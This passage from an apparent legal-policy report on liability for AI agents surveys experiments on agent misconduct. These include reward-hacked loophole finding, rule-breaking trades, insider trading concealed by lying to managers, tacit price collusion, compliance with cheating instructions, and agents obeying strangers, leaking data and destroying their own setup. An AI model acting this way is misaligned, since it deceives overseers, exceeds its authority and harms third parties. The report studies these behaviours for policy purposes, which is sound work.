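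Congress could also make part of the dispute irrelevant. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, S. 5051, on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to a summary of the draft from Warner's office (2026), AI agents would be able to access a range of online platforms openly and securely, and would owe their users a duty of loyalty. A platform such as Amazon might then have to let a customer's agent in, so it would no longer matter who was accessing the store. But the supplier's private order system is not a shopping platform, and a right to access Amazon would not determine who is responsible for breaking into that system.

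Settling the question of intent will take an appellate ruling or a statute. If LASST's suit survives, a California court will have to decide whether a company can "knowingly" cause access through agents when none of its staff knew about the agents' individual actions. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would not answer that question, but it might matter more in practice because it would show what care a developer owes to strangers. The CLAIM Act, which Wu describes as making it easier for third parties to sue developers, would cover the supplier's loss without relying on the hacking statutes.

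The most direct solution would be for Congress to write Ohm's substitution into the CFAA for civil claims only. Whoever puts an agent to work would be treated as having intended any access that would have been intentional if an employee had made it. The supplier could then prove its case from the agent's log, which shows that the agent found a password and used it to enter a system the shop had no permission to enter. Congress would have to decide whether the rule applies to the shop, which has $20,000, or to the company whose servers sent the agent its instructions.

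## Do agents break or get around rules unprompted

Whether a court finds the break-in at the supplier foreseeable depends partly on how often agents break rules without being told to. The PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face intrusion show that this happens, but a rate can't be calculated from incidents alone, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. Researchers have therefore tested agents in simulated markets, legal systems and offices, which lets them repeat a task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

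An agent's behavior may be called "unprompted" when its instructions tell it to obey the rules, don't mention them, or demand as much profit as possible, which many people would take as a hint to break them. Some experiments explicitly ask the agent to find loopholes. These test whether it obeys its user and provide little evidence of what it would do by itself.

### Training a model to score well

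Developers improve most models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes learn to raise the score in ways the developer did not want, which is called reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same process would teach a model to find legal loopholes, since regulations, like scoring rules, don't perfectly capture what their writers intend.

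SocioHack is a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real rules as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed, 20 contain a loophole that the researchers planted, and 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds. The model in training, the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and a description of how outcomes would earn points, then wrote a plan in plain language. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions from a hidden list, worked out their consequences from a fixed written description, and calculated a score.

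Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and showed that rule to the model in the next round. A plan that broke one of these rules earned no reward. Any other valid plan earned a reward of R = η + q, where η is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and q is the plan's rank within its batch, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the best score so far is 100, and a batch contains plans that score 120, 90 and 60, plus one that breaks an added rule. If the three valid plans get ranks of 1, 0.5 and 0, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the fourth plan gets 0. The average reward is 0.875, so training makes plans like the first two more likely and plans like the other two less likely. Because the added rules keep closing old routes, the model can keep beating its record only by finding new ones.

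Liu and colleagues measured success by comparing the model's plans with the amendments that had closed the loopholes in real life. The trained model's plans matched an average of 61.25 per cent of the amendments in the 32 historical systems (recall), and 90.85 per cent of the plans matched at least one amendment (precision). One broad plan can match many amendments, as in a system based on airline ticket rules, where a single plan matched nine out of ten.

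Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same number of attempts, without changing the model itself.

| Method | Precision, historical rules (%) | Recall, historical rules (%) | Recall, planted loopholes (%) | Recall, invented worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the plans in one go | 84.34 | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompting repeatedly with the added rules | 79.32 | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
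| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 78.73 | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.85 | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

The untrained model already matched more than half of the historical amendments, and training added 7.5 percentage points. Public sources describe the historical loopholes, so the model may have read about many of them before the experiment. But every method also found between 44 and 61 per cent of the planted loopholes, which the model cannot have read about. Reinforcement learning was not the best method on either planted set, although a model trained only on the historical rules later beat models trained on the planted sets by more than 15 points. Capable models seem able to find loopholes without such training, and training for a score makes them do it more reliably.

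The behaviour was also hard to stop. Liu and colleagues multiplied the scoring penalties by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but left most loopholes discoverable. On three high-stakes rule systems, the best of several changes to training reduced recall only from 0.70 to 0.57. Four other open-weight models matched between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical amendments. The model often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused when the task was simply to score well. When asked to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes.

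Gemini 3 Flash also matched plans to amendments, so people checked 100 pairs, half of which it had labelled as matches. Two people labelled each pair separately and agreed on 83 per cent, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's label was the same as the final one for 93 pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. This is high enough to trust the comparison between plans and amendments. In a separate check, people accepted 89.8 per cent of Gemini's translations of plans into actions.

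Neither check shows that a plan would work. Gemini calculated each outcome from a simplified description of the institution, whereas a real regulator can investigate, a court can consider the rule's purpose, and a business can stop dealing with the person exploiting it. The model that wrote the plans never carried one out. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage. The worry is that a company could train its agents on business results, such as the amount of refunds recovered, and so repeat the experiment with real customers.

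### Orders that break trading rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models without extra training. In its simulation, an agent starts with $100,000 and makes three trading decisions a day for ten days. The prompt sets out the market's rules, such as a 10 per cent limit on daily price changes or a ban on reselling shares on the day of purchase. Software checks every order and blocks those that break a rule, so the experiment measures attempted violations.

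Each agent traded under five sets of market rules, three objectives and two personas, one conservative and one aggressive. The neutral objective was to earn good returns "within all regulatory constraints". The second was to pursue only profit and push every boundary. The third was to profit without being detected, using loopholes if possible. Only the neutral objective tests what agents do when their user wants them to comply.

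Averaged over all these conditions, the software rejected 8.9 per cent of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 per cent from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9 per cent from Moonshot's Kimi K3. These averages favour agents that often place no orders, because a session without orders counts as having no rejections. Astra placed none in 42.5 per cent of its completed sessions. Dividing each rate by the share of sessions with at least one order removes this effect.

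| Model and measure | Neutral (%) | Maximum profit (%) | Avoid detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, all sessions | 6.9 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, sessions with orders | 14 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Fable, all sessions | 7.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Fable, sessions with orders | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Kimi K3, all sessions | 17.6 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K3, sessions with orders | 24 | 25 | 20 |

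When these agents traded, between 11 and 24 per cent of their orders failed even though the user had asked them to follow the rules. Demanding maximum profit raised the failure rate for Astra and Fable but barely changed it for Kimi. Asking for loopholes had no consistent effect. The comparison is rough because different objectives were tested on different price histories and Kimi completed only 77 per cent of its sessions.

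Many of the failures look more like carelessness than defiance. In an earlier test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, above the 10 per cent limit, but tried to sell it while stating that the order complied. Some violations were hard to avoid because the standard prompt left out how many shares the agent had bought that day. About a quarter of Kimi's rejected orders under the neutral objective broke no market rule and failed for reasons such as insufficient cash. Luo and colleagues do not infer intent from these results. They also built large price jumps into the fourth and seventh days to trigger the price limits, so the rates do not predict how often agents would break rules in a real market.

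A careless agent can still break the law, and whether its deployer can catch the mistakes matters for negligence. Luo and colleagues asked four models to review 256 earlier orders, half of which the software had blocked. Given the rules, the account and the order, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 blocked orders. When it also saw the trading agent's explanation, it approved 19. When it was also told to check each limit and each claim in the explanation, it approved 2. The effects on the other three models were unclear. A deployer who uses a second model to review an agent's orders should therefore give the reviewer a checklist, and should not assume that showing it the agent's explanation will help.

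### Insider trading under pressure

A 2023 experiment raised a more serious worry, that agents might knowingly break a rule and then hide it. Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio and gave it a tip about a company merger that it could not legally trade on. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and gave its manager a different reason, although the prompt did not tell it to lie.

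*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes what this shows. GPT-4 was playing a character, and changing its instructions from ones that encouraged profit to ones that strongly discouraged insider trading substantially changed how often it made the trade. On this view, the model continued a story that the researchers had supplied, so the result does not establish that the intent to deceive began with the model. This is a good objection to claims about the model's character, but it does little to reassure third parties. Businesses also give their agents roles, goals and bad quarterly results, and an investor on the other side of the trade loses the same amount wherever the intent began.

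In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and reported to the manager. They used four sets of instructions, ranging from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or conceal it. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, classified the results.

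Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs. Of those that did, 90.8 per cent hid the reason in their report, and 96.5 per cent of those kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. Single agents did all three in 31.0 per cent of runs. For teams, the three rates were 68.2, 91.4 and 99.8 per cent, and they did all three in 62.2 per cent of runs. Teams therefore traded illegally nearly twice as often as single agents, but both nearly always lied about it when they did.

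Part of the increase may come from how the researchers divided the work. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private market signals, so the agent making the decision received the tip as ordinary input for its task. This is a limitation of the experiment, but companies also divide work this way. An agent that would have recognised a problem with the tip may miss it in another agent's recommendation, much as the second agent in the refund example receives only a request for an order history.

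Ethical instructions worked for single agents but not for teams. Under the most severe pressure, which Onyame and colleagues call existential, teams with ethical instructions kept up the deception in 80 per cent of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents. With ruthless instructions the gap shrank to 19 points, presumably because single agents kept up the deception much more often than they did with ethical ones.

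Changing the models was more effective. Onyame and colleagues trained them on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of teams that made the trade fell from 68 to 37 per cent. They then had a small, honesty-trained model guide larger ones word by word as they wrote. After this second stage, teams kept up a deception in 15 per cent of runs, compared with 62 per cent originally. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most about three percentage points. If this works as well on the strongest models, a developer whose agents lie about illegal trades will find it hard to claim that it had no practical way to prevent it. However, the experiment used one fixed scenario, and the improvement could be smaller in varied real work.

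### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there was an agreement. If pricing agents settle on high prices by themselves, customers pay more even though no merchant has agreed to anything. This kind of regulatory evasion complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and kept notes for the next round. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. In this market, the competitive price is 1.47, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. One can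 measure how far a price p has moved towards monopoly with the index

Δ = (p − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 pricing agents 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One prompt told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. GPT-4 already stated this fact when asked, so the wording seems to have changed the agent's focus. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which is direct evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices up.

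More capable models have not removed the problem. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, an index of 0.71. Profits rose less, about 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. A merchant who wanted to compete fairly could easily miss this. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

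Other experiments have found similar behaviour, but its extent depends heavily on the model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reported that agents selling several goods divided the market between them. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeated the two-prompt experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the prompt about profitability and in 29 per cent with the other prompt.

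In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four firms in one market and tested the cheapest model from each of four providers. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make. With Gemini they captured 72 per cent, and with DeepSeek 24 per cent. With GPT they captured none, because they raised their prices above the monopoly level and lost customers, not because they competed. All the firms had the same instructions, so the differences must come from the models.

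Lee also had different models compete in the same market. Gemini tended to set the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. A law that punished only the firm whose agent led prices upward would therefore miss the firms that profited most, and those firms could truthfully say that their agents had always charged a little less.

Garra tested whether a warning is enough to stop agents from charging more than the competitive price. When it warned agents that someone was monitoring the market, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. When it instead deducted expected damages from the profit the agents saw, the average price fell to 1.51, and only three of seven runs ended above the competitive price. Seven runs are too few to give precise estimates.

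*Institutional AI* (2026) used larger samples, with 90 runs per condition, in a market where firms chose quantities instead of prices. Severe collusion occurred in 50.0 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with a prohibition in the prompt, and 5.6 per cent when an outside system enforced the rules with fines. For one model, GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse on average with the prohibition than without it.

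All these markets are simpler than real ones, and most didn't allow new competitors to enter. Garra found that adding a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the corresponding benchmark. High prices may therefore be a problem mainly where a few sellers dominate, as with flights on a minor route, and less where anyone can open an online shop.

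### Users who leave the cheating to the machine

In the studies described so far, a fixed sentence in a prompt stood in for the user. Real users choose their own words, and may prefer not to know how an agent gets its results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in the *Nature* paper *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

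In the main task, people rolled a die and received more money for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about three quarters were honest when they had to write an explicit rule, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they just had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Participants knew what was at stake in both cases, but setting a vague goal let them profit from lies without spelling them out.

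The researchers also had people write plain-language instructions for human agents and for language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and the models 93 per cent. In a second task, on tax evasion, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The most effective safeguard was a message that specifically forbade cheating in the task at hand, while more general appeals to ethics were less effective. The models tested were available by 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

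These results weaken the assumption that an agent's misconduct surprises its user. A shop owner who writes "get me as much back as you can, I don't care how" may be hoping for something illegal without ordering it. If a court considered only what the user ordered, a vague instruction would protect such a person better than a precise one. A better test would be what the user expected and whether they would have been willing to write it down. However, the participants were playing for small sums under no threat of punishment, and a business that could lose its licence may be more careful about the settings it chooses for an agent.

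In the die-roll task, more than half of the human agents refused an order that nearly every model carried out, so replacing people with models made violations more common. Most of the other experiments measure how often an agent breaks a rule without comparing it to a person in the same job, so they cannot show whether replacing an employee has this effect.

### Agents that obey strangers

An agent left running in an office or online also receives messages from people other than its user. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of such agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who was in effect both its user and its deployer.

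The agents often acted for strangers against their owners' interests. One agent promised to keep a secret for a woman who was not its owner, and she then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so after she confirmed the request, it wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

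The same agent gave another outsider a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him, after he claimed to be in a hurry. A different agent refused to give out a Social Security number that appeared in one of its owner's emails. When the outsider asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank account details. As in SocioHack, whether the agent refused depended on how harmful the request sounded.

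The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures could happen, which takes only one example. They did not estimate how often such failures occur. Their agents had far more freedom than a careful business would allow, and the software was at an early stage.

People started most of the agents' actions in the study, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents obey the wrong people than that they misbehave unprompted. This complicates liability in a way that the refund example does not. If a stranger persuades the shop's agent to attack the supplier, the stranger intended the harm, the shop gained nothing, and the provider sold an agent that could not tell its owner from anyone else.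 The law could sensibly hold all three responsible, but the supplier may never find the stranger.

### Training, instructions and users

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from experiments that keep everything else the same. Lee gave four models identical instructions, and their gains ranged from zero to 79 per cent of the possible monopoly gain. Onyame and colleagues retrained their models, which cut deception by about three quarters in the same scenario. These results support making developers responsible for at least part of the harm. They also suggest that designing agents to follow the law would have to rely more on training than on a paragraph of legal advice in the prompt.

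SocioHack is weaker evidence about products on sale, because the researchers trained the model themselves and it was already good at finding loopholes before training. Its main lesson is that developers and deployers take a known risk when they train an agent by rewarding sales, refunds or profit without checking how the agent achieved them.

Instructions clearly influence agents, but not reliably. A single sentence about profitability raised prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Garra, while a sentence forbidding collusion had little effect in *Institutional AI*. Ethical instructions restrained single agents under pressure but largely failed with teams. Specific prohibitions seem to work better than general ones, both for the dice and for the supervisor with a checklist. Deployers should therefore include specific prohibitions but not rely on them alone, because in the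 trading and market simulations, checks and penalties outside the model worked much better than instructions in the prompt.

Users are partly responsible too, and Köbis and colleagues show that they can be so without telling an agent to do anything illegal. But agents also submitted forbidden orders under ReguSim's neutral objective, even though the user had asked for compliance.

This evidence doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task, such as the refund, would use a password it found. The trading experiments tempted the agent in every run, whereas a shop's agent might face a temptation in one task in a thousand or one in a million. A court might call a violation by the same agent foreseeable in the first case and a freak accident in the second.

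### What field data could settle

Lee cites a 2024 study in which Assad and colleagues measured how older pricing software affected German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Researchers could repeat this study for language models, since Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. The best test would compare similar routes or products on which sellers adopted such tools at different times.

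To measure how often agents break other kinds of rules, companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents performed, how many of those offered a forbidden shortcut, and how often the agents took it. They would also need to record the user's request and the agent's permissions for each task. Figures for human employees doing the same work would show whether agents break rules more often than the people they replace.

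Agent providers could learn a lot about violations from changes they already make. When a provider switches to a new model without changing customers' instructions or tools, a sudden rise in violations suggests that the model is the cause. If the provider adds a specific prohibition for a random half of its customers, any lasting difference in violations between the two halves measures the prohibition's effect. If 1,000 shops use the same agent and ten of them account for nearly all the break-ins, the provider should first examine what those ten owners asked for and what they let the agent access.

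## Can the law reach agents whose owners are hidden, abroad or missing

So far the supplier has known where to find the shop, even though the shop could not pay in full. If the agent's owner is hidden, abroad or gone, the supplier may recover nothing, even with a perfect legal claim.

The best-documented evasion of this kind involves people and cryptocurrency firms, not LLM agents. Much of the writing about agents consists of predictions about what they will make possible.

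### Owners and providers in another country

Suppose the supplier is in Ohio and the company that owns the refund agent is abroad. The supplier has to deliver the court papers, persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction over the company, and then collect the money wherever the company keeps its assets. A foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment.

Legislators often respond by applying their laws to companies abroad. The EU's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its transparency duties can also bind a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. But incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself to trigger those duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency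 guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. A provider could therefore ban European customers in its terms, do little to keep them out, and call any European use unauthorised. A regulator would then have to decide whether the ban was genuine.

A provider with many paying customers in Europe will probably comply to keep them, but one that gives its software away from a distant country has much less to lose. Refusing to comply is not always evasion. Kurtz and Krawiecka found that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI, so a company that obeys a regulator in one place may break the law in another.

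The evidence that businesses go abroad to escape supervision comes from cryptocurrency. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants countries to address the risks from offshore crypto firms, privately held wallets and decentralised finance (FATF, 2026). New Kerala reports FATF's finding that criminals have used offshore firms to convert the proceeds of scam compounds and to support terrorist groups. Some unlicensed firms reached the regulated market by posing as private customers of licensed firms. An agent provider could do the same by opening an ordinary account with a cloud company and running thousands of other people's agents through it.

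Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, the Durbin–Hawley liability bill, would require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States to receive court papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer that failed to do so could not deploy any AI system in the country, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban, and a public register would list every representative.

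A representative who accepts legal papers for the developer would save the supplier months of trying to deliver them, but would not help it collect, because the representative does not owe the money. If the developer is out of reach, the bill makes the deployer pay, which works when a foreign company trained the model and an American shop used it. If both are abroad, the supplier still has trouble collecting. An injunction also does little against a developer that already ignores American law, unless cloud companies and app stores in the United States have to obey it too.

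### Companies run by software

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued. If software could control a company with no human owners, the software would have most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any legislature granting it that status.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already allows a program to control a company that has no owners. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a founder who sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, or owner. The company adopts an operating agreement, its internal rulebook, that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers the computer and the rights to the software to the company, and then leaves. The company now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's decisions.

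Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if it fitted their wording. Bayern replies that the founder could instead create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each still had a member. The founder could also stay on as a member under rules that practically prevent them from overruling the software. Only one state's courts need to accept such an arrangement, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

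LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that software could control a company with no human in charge, and considers this very dangerous. He predicts that such companies would do best in crime, because software has no body to imprison and no fear of capture. Governments could not easily stop them, because a company facing a strict rule in one state can move its registration to another, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict. Most American states also allowed anonymous companies when he was writing, so officials could not tell which ones had a human in control.

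State laws that deny legal personhood to AI do not obviously prevent software from running a company, because the legal person is the company. But LoPucki's prediction and Bayern's interpretation of the statutes do not show that software-run companies have become a common way to escape the law.

A company without members would be easier to pursue than either side suggests. Bayern points out that it must obey outside regulation and that a state can seek to dissolve it. If the supplier sued and the software failed to hire a lawyer, the supplier could win by default and seize whatever the company owned. The supplier should worry more about a company that appears to be run by software but has a person behind it who collects the profits. A court could reach that person's bank account and home if anyone knew the person's name. Requiring companies to disclose who controls them would help identify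 that person and would also catch ordinary fraudsters.

### Open-weight agents on private computers

An owner who wants to avoid companies can download an open-weight model and run the agent on a computer at home. No agent provider then has a record of its tool calls or an account to suspend. If the agent breaks into the supplier's system, the best evidence of what it did is on the owner's computer, and the owner has more reason than anyone to erase it.

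The software to run such agents already exists. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, the personal assistant, as an open-source framework for deploying agents that control their own digital wallets. Most people who run models privately have innocent reasons, such as keeping their files away from a cloud company. No one knows how many do it to avoid enforcement, and counting them would be difficult because a count would miss those who hide successfully.

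Finding the owner is a bigger problem here than the legal rules. Negligence and criminal law apply to a person at home as much as to a company. The AI LEAD Act would go further, since its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own personal or commercial use. Someone who adapted a downloaded model and ran it at home could face a developer's liability, but the supplier would still have to find out who that person was.

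### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

When a shop owes money, a court can order its bank to pay. If the shop's agent instead keeps $20,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, the money can be moved only with the wallet's private key. A judge can order the owner to hand over the key and punish a refusal, but that won't work if the owner is anonymous or if only the software can use the key.

Financial regulation has mostly avoided this difficulty by supervising the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the approach in the United States to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which classifies exchanges, but not people who merely use virtual currency, as money transmitters. An agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly can earn and spend without an exchange for as long as it finds others who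 accept the same currency.

Agents already handle cryptocurrency. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that agents on one platform, Virtuals, paid each other over $3 million without any system for holding the money until the work was done. Nobody has audited the figure, and it does not show that the agents lacked owners. A 2025 paper is titled *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*. The clearest example of such a vector would be an agent with an untraceable owner and enough money to keep running, but this is still a prediction.

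Some cryptocurrencies are easier to seize than others. The company behind a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can usually freeze tokens in a particular wallet, but nobody can do this with bitcoin. Regulators can also supervise more kinds of business, as FinCEN did in 2019 with anonymising mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that one argument for treating the people behind such a service as a regulated business is that they put continuing effort into running it. The same reasoning could cover someone who pays for an agent's servers, updates its software and takes a share of its earnings, even if that person never handles the key to the agent's wallet.

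### Who counts as a crypto-asset service provider

People could divide a task until no one meets a legal definition, such as the one in the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which requires a licence from businesses that provide crypto services to clients. PwC Legal's *After the MiCAR Cliff Edge* (2026) explains that firms without a licence had to stop serving EU clients on 1 July 2026.

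Suppose a shop in Madrid has $10,000 in cryptocurrency and uses an agent to invest it. The agent picks the trades, and several companies supply the parts. MiCA does not define automated trading as a service of its own. ESMA's *Does automated trading fall within the scope of MiCA crypto-asset services?* (2025), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, therefore looks at which service a firm actually provides. Applying that approach gives roughly these results:

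| Party | Role in the example | Probable position under MiCA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Chooses trades | Not a provider, because it is not a legal person or other undertaking |
| The shop | Invests its own money | Not a provider, because it has no clients |
| Agent provider | Runs the trading service and decides how to invest customers' money | Probably needs a licence, for example for portfolio management |
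| Wallet company | Supplies software, while only the shop controls the key | Generally outside the rules |
| Host that holds the key | Safeguards and transfers the shop's tokens | Needs a licence |
| Host that rents out computing power | Runs whatever customers install | Outside the rules |

The host's legal position depends on whether it holds the key to the tokens. If it does, and the tokens are stablecoins tied to an official currency, it may need a second licence. The European Banking Authority's *Opinion on the Interplay between PSD2 and MiCA* (2025) treats safeguarding such tokens for clients as a payment service, and advises national regulators to require authorisation for it after 1 March 2026.

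Suppose the designers want to avoid licences altogether. A group of volunteers publishes the trading software for free, the wallet company leaves the key with the shop, and the host only rents out computers. The shop gets much the same service as before, but nobody holds its money or has it as an investment client. MiCA also excludes services that operate in a fully decentralised way without any intermediary, so a regulator may find no one to license.

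This is hard to achieve in practice because someone usually wants to be paid or keep control. LegalBison's *Can You Operate Crypto Services in the EU Without a CASP License?* notes that MiCA applies to those whose "business is the provision" of a service, which would include a volunteer group that charged a fee for managing each portfolio. PwC Legal warns that wallets with shared keys or recovery mechanisms may lose their exemption, and that misclassifying a service is no defence. Paragraph's *Understanding the Mamo Example (DeFi Agent Earning Yield)* concludes that MiCA may well apply to Mamo, an agent on the market that moves customers' bitcoin between lending pools to earn more interest.

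Similar problems predate LLM agents in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain lend and trade without a bank. People had about $86.6 billion locked in such programs in May 2026, compared with $46.9 billion three years earlier, according to figures cited by FATF (2026). FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026) updates guidance from 2021, under which regulators look for anyone with control or sufficient influence, even if a service claims to be decentralised. This is a better test for agents than asking who signed each transaction, because it would identify a person who can change the agent's instructions or collect its fees, even if other companies perform the individual steps.

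### The EU AI Act and agents built from several firms' parts

The EU AI Act also assigns duties by role, but it has no separate role for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents. In the refund example, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the agent provider is the provider of an AI system, and the shop is the deployer.

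Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Chasing refunds is not on the list, so an agent meant for that purpose would escape the strictest rules even if it ended up breaking into a supplier's system. The EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

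An agent provider might try to stay off the high-risk list by stating a harmless purpose for a product that can do almost anything. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are meant to prevent this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer will not work if other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

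Suppose the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses, but the shop still uses the agent to rank job applicants, which is one of them. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the shop becomes the system's provider because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. It would normally have to give the shop technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But if it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one, it owes none of this, and the shop must meet a provider's legal duties with no right to its help.

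That result is defensible, because the shopkeeper ignored the provider's limits. But it can leave legal responsibility with someone who is unable to do the work it requires. Applicants turned down because of a biased ranking would know whom to hold responsible, but the shop would probably have no records showing how the ranking was produced.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the line between provider and deployer collapses when a business takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database, turning a program that writes text into one that acts. The business can still fall under the Act, because a single company can hold both roles. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says that a firm running a model on its own servers for its employees is generally both provider and deployer. The Act does leave a gap for individuals, because it exempts people who use AI for purely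 personal purposes, although other laws still apply to them.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its parts. Most free and open-source suppliers are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. A small business that had anonymously downloaded a foreign AI company's model could hardly get that company to sign such an agreement.

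Some agents also change after deployment as they collect memories and gain tools. Under the Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can become its new provider. Nannini (2026) notes in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such a modification can be hard to tell from adaptation the provider expected. If an agent's behavior drifts over six months without anyone deciding to change it, there may be no new provider. Leaving the original provider responsible would make sense in that case, since it chose to sell a system that could drift.

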